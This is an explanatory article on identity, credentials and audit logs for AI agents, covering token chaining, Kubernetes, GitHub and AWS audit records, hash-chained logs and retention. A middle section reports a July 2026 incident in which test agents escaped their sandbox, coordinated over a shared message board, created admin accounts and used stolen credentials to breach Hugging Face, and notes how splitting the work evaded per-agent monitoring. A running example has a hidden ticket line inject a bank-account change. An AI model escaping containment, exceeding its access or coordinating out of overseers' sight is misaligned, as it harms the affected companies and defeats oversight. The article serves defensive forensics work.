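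At other times no user is involved. When the agent that watches the company's servers restarts a failed service at 03:00, it acts on its own authority, and its token names no separate person. The company can still assign the agent an owner. Otsuka and colleagues cite a practitioners' group that wants an owner on record for every such identity, and South describes an experimental extension to a common account-management standard that would list an agent's owners. An owner is responsible for the agent's existence and permissions but did not necessarily request a particular restart, so a log should record the owner and the requester in separate fields.

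### What disappears between organisations

Within one company, the platform team can make every system read the same fields. This gets harder when an agent calls another company's service, because the two companies have different issuers and neither can inspect the other's machines.

Suppose an outside vendor runs the ticket tracker, and the coding agent wants to post a comment there for Dana. Kasselman and colleagues recommend a method called identity and authorization chaining:

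1. The agent sends its current token to its own company's authorization server.
2. That server returns a signed grant for the vendor's authorization server.
3. The agent presents the grant to the vendor's server, which issues an access token for the tracker.

The two servers must be configured beforehand to trust each other. The vendor's server then sets the contents of the new token. If it copies only Dana's name, the tracker will log the comment as hers, even though her company recorded the delegation. If it also copies `coding-agent`, the vendor has the agent's name but not the evidence behind it. The vendor can't check the company's Kubernetes machines to see which image was running, so it has to trust the company's server. South sees this as the main limit on SPIFFE outside one organisation.

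Permissions may not carry over either. Otsuka and colleagues note that services in a chain lack a shared vocabulary for comparing permissions. The vendor can't automatically check that its own `comment:create` permission is no broader than what Dana's company allowed, so an investigator may be unable to tell at which step an agent gained a permission nobody meant to give it.

Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents describe themselves to systems they haven't dealt with before. Each agent publishes a file called an Agent Card, which lists its name, address and skills, and the operator may sign it. The signature shows who published the card but doesn't prove that the description is true, since no third party has checked which model the agent uses or how it behaves.

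Better standards wouldn't remove every gap, because companies have good reasons to withhold some of this information. The IETF draft requires companies to keep the user's identity from unrelated services and to disclose across organisations only what the receiving service needs for its decision. South warns that records that let an auditor trace an agent would also let outsiders profile the person behind it. A vendor that sees every comment, search and purchase by Dana's agents could learn a lot about her work.

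As a compromise, the company can give the vendor a pseudonym for each user and keep the list of real names. The vendor can then see that the same person's agent posted two comments, and can block that person's agents without blocking anyone else's. To learn who the person is, the vendor has to ask the company. This protects Dana, but attribution depends on whether the company still has the list and is willing to answer.

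### How often agents share credentials

Many companies have not given their agents their own identities. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures from a 2026 report by Gravitee, which sells software for managing APIs and agents. In Gravitee's survey, 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys, and 21.9% treated agents as separate identities. Only 24.4% reported full visibility into what their agents sent to one another.

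These numbers may be unreliable. Otsuka and colleagues don't give the number of respondents or explain how Gravitee chose them, and Gravitee sells agent management software, so it benefits from a finding that companies manage agents badly. Otsuka and colleagues also present the first two figures as shares of one total, with the remaining companies using human credentials. That would leave 32.5%, which they don't report, so the figures may come from separate questions with overlapping answers.

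A larger but less relevant figure in their survey comes from Entro Security, which analysed 27 million non-human identities in companies and counted 144 for every human one. The count includes service accounts and machine credentials of every kind, so it indicates how many identities a company has to track, not how many agents share them.

The surveys are consistent with what NIST has reported about people giving agents their own passwords. Shared and borrowed credentials are probably common, but the evidence is too weak to support a figure as precise as 45.6%.

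### Shared credentials in the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got out of their isolated environment and broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The two companies' investigations into which agents had acted are unusually well documented.

OpenAI's technical report describes a research environment in which each run had its own isolated container. By design, many of these containers used the same credential for an internal service that supplied software packages, so the service treated them as a single user.

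On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in this environment. Responders linked it to an evaluation called ExploitGym, despite the shared credential. The staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. OpenAI already knew which evaluation was responsible, so a more precise name would have helped only if it had changed someone's judgement of how serious the activity was.

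OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research containers on 5 and 6 July, before the breach of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Replacing the credential therefore didn't prevent the breach, and it would be wrong to claim that container identities would have prevented it.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and made it public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes many thousands of actions from "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes". The company used its own AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct what the intruder had done and which credentials it had touched. Hugging Face still couldn't tell which model was involved, and its disclosure named no organisation behind the attack.

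At first, OpenAI didn't know its own agents were involved either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the company learned of its agents' role about a week after the breach.

Matching evidence from OpenAI and Hugging Face linked the incident to OpenAI's agents. On 19 July, an alert about unusual identity-related calls led OpenAI to investigate its package service again. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on a third company's service. They warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package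 service. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement on 21 July.

None of that evidence was an identity issued to an agent. The credentials belonged to Hugging Face, so they showed whom the agents had stolen from. They were useful because they were long and random, so two investigations were very unlikely to find the same ones by chance. The network name pointed to OpenAI but not to any particular container. If the agents had not left stolen credentials where OpenAI could find them, the two companies might have taken longer to compare findings.

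If each container had had its own credential, OpenAI's package service could have logged which container made each request. Responders could then have counted the containers involved and matched them to evaluation runs. They could also have cut off a few containers without interrupting the rest, whereas revoking a shared credential cuts off every container that uses it.

Even with separate credentials, the agents could have used the package service, because OpenAI had given them access to it. They had been leaving messages for one another there since May, at first with the shared credential and without exploiting any flaw. Forty agents with their own credentials can exchange messages just as well if each has permission to write where the others can read. Separate credentials would have made it easier to see which agent wrote each message, but preventing the exchange requires narrower permissions.

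Container credentials would not have appeared in Hugging Face's logs either, because the agents used credentials belonging to Hugging Face's users, which they had found exposed on the internet. Some of the activity therefore carried the names of users who didn't know about it. An agent that finds somebody else's credential doesn't have to present its own, however good the identity its company gave it. The agents had also created administrator accounts for themselves inside OpenAI's package service, under names that no issuer had attested. Responders removed 22 of these accounts on 20 July.

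The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, concluded that companies should give agents narrow, short-lived credentials and limit their outgoing connections. It blamed the shared package service for having more access than it needed. That criticism is fair, but giving the containers separate credentials wouldn't have reduced the service's own access.

The Cloud Security Alliance's advice on monitoring gives a better reason for separate credentials. It points out that installing a package, looking up a credential and sending a request to an outside address each look ordinary, and that the breach is visible only in the whole sequence. A monitoring program can assemble that sequence only if it can identify which calls came from the same agent. If hundreds of containers share one credential, their calls arrive as a single stream, in which almost any combination of ordinary actions will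 eventually appear.

Tracking each agent separately might also have missed the attack, because the agents divided the work. One agent could find a credential and another could use it, so neither agent's record would contain the full sequence. Forlini reports that METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI asked to examine the agents' behaviour, found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

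METR and Redwood Research used about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, to determine what individual agents did. One agent that coordinated others had named itself PHASEONE[BIG]. The name helped the researchers follow the conversation, but any other agent could have signed a message with it. A credential for each container would have let the researchers check which agent wrote each message. A second identifier, shared by every container in the same evaluation, would have let a monitoring program connect the parts of the attack.

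## Audit after the container and credential are gone

The platform deleted the coding agent's pod at 09:12 on 7 October, and the pod's token expired at 09:15. When the customer calls about the new bank account three weeks later, the investigators can't inspect either one, so they depend on what other systems recorded while the agent ran.

Short-lived identities may make an investigator's job easier, because a fresh token belongs to one run and lasts a few minutes, while a shared API key may appear in a million log entries from forty agents over a year. They may also make the job harder, because the logs refer to containers and credentials that soon stop existing. An investigator can log in to a long-running server to examine a suspicious service, but can't do the same with a deleted pod.

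Which view is right depends mostly on what the issuer recorded when it issued the token. The token ID `7f3c9a52` is unique but random, so investigators can trace it to one of the forty runs only if the issuer recorded which pod received it. Otherwise, they have only the token's subject, `coding-agent`, which all forty copies share, and the token is no better as evidence than a shared API key.

The first view also depends on each credential being distinct. SPIFFE allows copies on the same machine to share a certificate, a private key and even a token ID, and issuance records cannot be used to distinguish copies that share all three.

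### Joining four logs

Suppose the company kept everything it needed. The investigators start with the push and follow one shared value from each log to the next:

| Log | What it recorded | Value that leads to the next log |
|---|---|---|
| Code host | At 09:11, a push to `agent/ticket-4812` with token `7f3c9a52` | Token ID |
| Issuer | At 09:00, token `7f3c9a52` issued to pod `5e0bd49b` | Pod UID |
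| Kubernetes | At 09:00, pod `5e0bd49b` created from a particular image, with the label `ticket-4812` | Ticket number |
| Ticket tracker | At 09:00, ticket 4812 assigned to the coding agent by Dana | None needed |

Losing any one of these logs breaks the chain at a different place:

| Missing log | What the investigators can still establish | What they can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Code host | The change itself, which is in the pull request | Which token made the push |
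| Issuer | That `coding-agent` pushed the change at 09:11 | Which of the forty pods received the token |
| Kubernetes | Which pod received the token | Which image it ran and which ticket it had |
| Ticket tracker | The pod, the image and the ticket number | Who assigned the ticket and what it said |

Other clues can sometimes fill a gap. The branch name contains the ticket number, so investigators could use it to trace the push to a ticket. But the forty copies can push to one another's branches, so a hijacked copy working on a different ticket could have made the push. Timing rules out only the pods that hadn't started or had already stopped by 09:11, so it helps little if forty were running then. If only one was running, it is the most likely source of the push.

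The complete chain identifies the pod that received the token, but the push may have come from somewhere else. If `7f3c9a52` was a bearer token, somebody who copied it could have used it from another machine. The investigators would need the caller's network address from the code host, or proof of possession, to rule that out.

### What GitHub, Kubernetes and AWS record

GitHub's audit log can identify the token behind a push. GitHub's *Authentication Metadata for Git Events* (2023) announced that entries for Git operations could include a hash of the token or key. GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise* also lists the type of authentication and the token's scopes.

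To search for a token's activity, an investigator needs the token's SHA-256 hash. Anyone with the token can compute the hash, but the coding agent's token disappeared with its container. The issuer or credential broker therefore has to store the hash when it hands out the token. It could store the token instead, but then it would be keeping working credentials. GitHub's example uses a base64 hash, so a company that stored its hashes in hexadecimal would have to convert them first.

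In Kubernetes, the shared value is a credential ID. Every service account token gets a random one, a feature that became permanent in version 1.32. The API server logs the ID when it issues the token and with each request that uses the token. An administrator who notices strange requests from an unknown account can search the log for the ID, find the entry for the token's creation, and see who requested it. If the requester also used a service account token, the administrator can repeat the search until they find the original requester.

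This works only for requests to the Kubernetes API. If the agent presents its token to an outside service, the cluster's log shows that the token was issued but not that it was used. The outside service's log can supply the missing record if it includes the token's ID or the pod's UID, both of which are in the token.

Kubernetes keeps no audit log until an administrator gives the API server an audit policy, a file of rules about what to log. Kubernetes' *Auditing* describes four levels of detail: nothing, metadata (such as the user, time and action), metadata and the request body, or metadata, the request body and the response.

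The reconstruction above requires the company to log pod creation at the highest level, as Kubernetes' sample policy does, because only the response contains both the image and the pod's UID. Metadata would show that the platform created a pod but not which image it requested. The request body contains the image but not the UID, because Kubernetes assigns the UID while handling the request.

The sample policy still doesn't record which version of an image ran if the pod's definition gives only a tag, such as `coding-agent:latest`. The machine looks up the version when it downloads the image and reports it in a later status update, but the policy logs only the metadata of status updates. A company that wants to know three weeks later which image ran should put the image's exact digest in the pod's definition.

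AWS CloudTrail logs calls to Amazon's cloud services. When a caller uses temporary credentials, CloudTrail records the role, a session name, the access key's ID and the issuer of the session. It also logs the earlier call that obtained the credentials, so an investigator can match the two entries by key ID. Reading a file from a storage bucket is a "data event", which CloudTrail doesn't log unless the company turns that on. The agent's download of sample invoices may therefore leave no entry.

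Matching random key IDs gets tedious when a program moves through several roles. A company can instead configure a role to require a source identity, a value that the caller sets when the session starts and that AWS copies into the session's log entries. Red Canary, a security company, recommends this so that investigators can trace a session without relying on temporary key IDs. A credential broker could set this value to the run number. If the agent's own program sets it, an intruder in the container might be able to choose a misleading one.

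When an outside product provider acts in a customer's AWS account under temporary delegated access, a separate field, `invokedByDelegate`, contains the provider's account ID, according to AWS's *CloudTrail*. The customer can see which provider made the call, but would have to ask that provider which of its agents was responsible.

### What disappears with the container

The logs contain calls to other systems. Much of what the agent did before each call happened inside the container, and the platform deleted it at 09:12:

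- the program's memory, including the private key and perhaps the conversation with the model
- files that the agent downloaded or changed but didn't push
- the list of running processes and open network connections
- anything the agent's program printed, unless another program had already copied it elsewhere

Suppose a malicious package changed the account number. The image doesn't contain the package, because the agent installed it at 09:04. If the package registry has since removed that version, the deleted container may have held the only copy the company could have examined.

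The company could save this evidence if it noticed the problem while the container was running, but logs often arrive too late. CloudTrail delivers entries an average of about five minutes after a call, with no guarantee, according to AWS's *Getting and viewing your CloudTrail log files*. If the package makes a suspicious call at 09:04, the entry arrives at about 09:09, and the monitoring software has three minutes to react before the platform deletes the pod. An entry for a call at 09:08 arrives after the pod has gone. According to the security vendor Tracebit, AWS quoted 15 minutes until March 2023. That is longer than the coding agent's whole run.

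An optional CloudTrail feature that reports unusual activity typically takes up to 30 minutes to do so. Kubernetes is faster at sending its log to another system, by default waiting at most 30 seconds before batching the entries. A monitoring program could therefore still have more than four minutes to cancel a five-minute credential or save the container.

The company could also keep each container's files for a day after the container stops, but this takes a lot of space. If 10,000 twelve-minute containers are running at any moment, the platform starts 1.2 million a day. If each writes 100 megabytes, a day's worth is 120 terabytes. The files would also include any credentials the agent left on disk.

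It takes fewer resources to record the important parts elsewhere as they happen. If the program that calls the model runs outside the container, as in Anthropic's Managed Agents, it can save each message, tool call and result where code in the container can't reach them. That record would include the command that installed the package, with the package's name and perhaps its version, but not what the package did in memory.

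### 480,000 records a day, or 5.76 million

Shorter credential lifetimes mean more issuance records. If 10,000 containers run continuously and renew halfway through each credential's lifetime, the issuer writes:

| Credential lifetime | Renewal every | Records per day | Storage for 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 480,000 | 86 gigabytes |
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 5.76 million | 1.04 terabytes |

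The storage figures assume one kilobyte per record. A terabyte is cheap to store, and records of what the agents did would probably take up much more space. If each of the same containers made five calls a minute, they would produce 72 million call records a day.

Losing records is a bigger risk than running out of space. When Kubernetes sends its audit log to another system, it holds up to 10,000 events in a buffer by default and drops new ones if the buffer overflows. Suppose the company's issuer has a buffer of the same size and the central log stops accepting records. The buffer fills in 30 minutes with one-hour credentials and in 2.5 minutes with five-minute credentials. After that, the issuer keeps issuing tokens but drops their records, so nobody can later trace those tokens to a pod.

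The issuer could refuse to issue any token it can't log. Kubernetes has a similar mode, `blocking-strict`, in which a request fails if the API server can't log its arrival. Every request that goes through is then recorded, but if the logging system fails, every agent that needs a credential stops.

Agents can also flood a log by themselves. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that an agent may keep retrying after it is refused, whereas a person usually stops. Their system therefore keeps one row for each type of unknown action that a customer's agents attempt, regardless of the number of attempts. This works well for finding actions that the rules don't cover yet, but it would be a poor audit trail because an investigator couldn't tell which attempt came from which run.

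If the issuer puts the pod's UID in every token and the code host logs it, the investigators can connect the push to the ticket with one record per pod instead of an issuance record for each renewal. But if the company kept only one record per pod, it couldn't check whether its issuer signed a particular token, which is how the Cyber Safety Review Board proposed to catch forgeries.

### The minimum that the IETF draft requires

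The July draft by Kasselman and colleagues treats logging as a security control and lists the minimum contents of an audit record. For the push to the invoice page, they might be:

| Required content | Example |
|---|---|
| The authenticated agent's identifier | `coding-agent` |
| The user or system it acted for, if any | Dana |
| The resource or tool | The `invoices` repository |
| The requested action and the decision | Push to `agent/ticket-4812`, allowed |
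| The time and an ID for the request or transaction | 09:11:04, request `c41e` |
| Any security assessment that influenced the decision | Pod and service account matched the rules |
| Any revocation or other response, and its cause | None |

A company could record all of this and still not know which copy of the agent made the push. The list doesn't include the token ID, the pod, the image or the model, and forty copies may share the agent's identifier. The request ID identifies the copy only if the issuer or broker recorded it with the pod's UID. Elsewhere the draft advises services to log a token's ID or hash instead of the token itself, and a company that follows this advice as well can trace the push to the copy that made it.

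The draft also requires logs to be durable and tamper-evident, which means changes to them leave traces. It sets no minimum retention period, leaving that to each company's security policy.

### When the company investigates itself

Suppose the customer wants the company to refund the money that went to the attacker, and the company produces a log to show that it followed its own rules. The customer has little reason to trust the log. Oswal and Cadeddu describe an ordinary log as "written, stored and displayed by the same party whose behaviour it evidences". They consider such a log good enough for fixing bugs but inadequate in a dispute.

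A hash chain makes a log harder to alter without anyone noticing. The company computes a fingerprint of each record with a hash function H and includes the previous fingerprint in the next calculation:

```
h1 = H(record 1)
h2 = H(h1, record 2)
h3 = H(h2, record 3)
```

If somebody changes record 1, h1, h2 and h3 all change. Anyone who saved the old h3 can detect this by recomputing the chain and comparing the new h3 with the old one. Oswal and Cadeddu's system also signs each record with a key that never leaves a key management service, and lets customers check an exported copy of the records with a separate program.

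The two concede that somebody with access to both the database and the signing service could rewrite the whole history and sign it again. The new chain would be consistent, so only a person with an earlier export could detect the change. A chain also can't reveal an event the company never recorded, and an export might be incomplete even if every record in it is valid. Their own software once got this wrong, so they now want an export to be marked incomplete whenever the system can't determine whether it is complete.

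Their software for verifying records also failed, checking nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. The chain was of little use as a warning system during that time, although somebody could still have checked it later.

Signing also takes time, so agents have to queue if the system waits for each signature before letting them act. Signing a little later avoids the queue but briefly leaves the record open to alteration. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that a company should therefore treat the timing of signatures as a security decision as well as a matter of speed.

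Another answer, proposed in *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026), is for the agent to sign each request and the service to sign the result. For the push, the code host would hold the agent's signature on the request, and the company would hold the code host's signature on the result. Neither could later produce a different version without the other's key.

The proposal allows signatures to use either a private key or a shared secret. A receipt can settle a dispute only if the signer used a private key, because either side could have made it with a shared secret. A receipt also can't show whether the agent or a malicious package inside its container signed the push.

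Short-lived credentials make old signatures harder to check. To check an agent's signature three weeks later, an investigator needs the agent's public key, the credential that links the key to a name, and the issuer's public key from the day of signing. The issuer removes old keys from its published list when it replaces them, so the company has to archive them. A thief who later steals one of the issuer's old private keys could forge a credential and a backdated receipt. A receipt that an outsider stored before the theft would still be good evidence.

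That is one reason to keep a copy with somebody else. Every hour, the company could send the latest fingerprint from its hash chain to an auditor or the customer. A fingerprint is only a few dozen characters long and reveals nothing about the records, but it lets the recipient prove whether the company has since altered any record made before it. The company could still rewrite records made since the last fingerprint. Rajagopalan (whose company, MACAW Security, works on protecting agents) and Rao also use hash chains, but their design assumes that the central logging service is trustworthy, so it doesn't protect a customer who distrusts its operator.

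None of these methods corrects a record that was wrong when it was written. If the company's broker recorded the wrong pod at 09:11, the chain preserves the mistake. Separate logs from organisations with different interests are better protection, since the code host has no obvious reason to help the company hide a push. In the July 2026 incident, matching evidence from OpenAI's and Hugging Face's investigations connected the attack to OpenAI's agents.

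### Why the agent made the call

The investigators can now show that the coding agent pushed the change, that it was working on Dana's ticket, and that every rule allowed the push. They still don't know why the agent changed a bank account number when its instructions were to fix a date format.

The logs described so far weren't designed to explain why an agent acted. Kubernetes entries can include a field called `authorization.k8s.io/reason`, which Kubernetes' *Audit Annotations* describes as the reason for the access decision. The field might point to the rule that let the agent read a pod's logs, but it doesn't explain why the agent read them.

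One of the threats Podala Narasimha identifies is that nobody can connect an action to the person who requested it, the prompt and any approval. The paper recommends a single trace that links the request, each model and tool call, the resulting change and any approval. It also acknowledges that rules can't determine whether a permitted action is wise.

For the invoice ticket, a trace like this would contain the text that the agent sent to the model at 09:01, including the hidden line with the new account number. The investigators could then see where the number came from and look for whoever edited the ticket. A hash of the ticket would take less space, but if the attacker later deleted the hidden line, the hash would show only that the ticket had changed, not what it used to say.

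The model's own explanation is weaker evidence than the text it received. A model may write "updating payment details as requested" before it makes the edit, but that sentence is also model output and may leave out whatever actually influenced the edit. The trace can show that the hidden line was in the model's input, but this doesn't prove that the line caused the change. If the same model is still available, the company could test this by running the ticket several times with the line and several times without it. If the account number changed only when the line was present, that would be good evidence that the line caused the change.

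### Retention periods and privacy

The investigators in this example were lucky that the company kept its own copy of the code host's log. In 2024, GitHub's *Viewing the audit logs for organizations in your enterprise account* listed retention of 180 days for most events but seven days for Git events. Under the seven-day limit, GitHub's record of the push would have expired on 14 October, two weeks before the customer called.

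Records of automated builds and tests may now disappear sooner as well. GitHub used to keep them for at least 400 days, whatever the customer's settings. Since 1 October 2026, how long it keeps them has depended on a setting that defaults to 90 days, according to Private DevOps. A company that had lowered this setting to save space on build files now loses its run history at the same time as those files.

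The EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers of these systems, and organisations that use them, will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially data protection law, provide otherwise. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

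An agent that edits an invoice page is unlikely to count as high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants generally would. A company that runs a hiring agent like this couldn't rely on the GitHub periods above, because even 180 days is slightly less than six months.

Keeping traces longer increases the risk to privacy. A trace detailed enough to explain the push contains the ticket, parts of the code and whatever else the agent read, which might include customers' names and bank details. It also shows which tasks Dana gave her agents and when, so a manager could use it to monitor her work. Any working API key the agent printed would be in the trace too, and a thief who broke into the archive could use it.

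Recording less can reduce the risk. When an agent attempts an action that Oswal and Cadeddu's system doesn't recognise, the system stores the names of the inputs but never their values, because nobody has yet decided which values are safe to keep. For the invoice page, such a record might show that the agent edited a field called `account_number`, but not the old or new number, or the hidden line in the ticket.

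The company could instead keep different records for different periods. It might keep token IDs, pod UIDs and ticket numbers for a year, since they reveal fairly little, and delete the full text of each run after 60 days. Only a few investigators could read the text. Sixty days would have been enough here, because the customer called after three weeks. If the customer had noticed the new bank account after three months, the company could still have traced the push to Dana's ticket, but would no longer have had its own copy of what the agent read.
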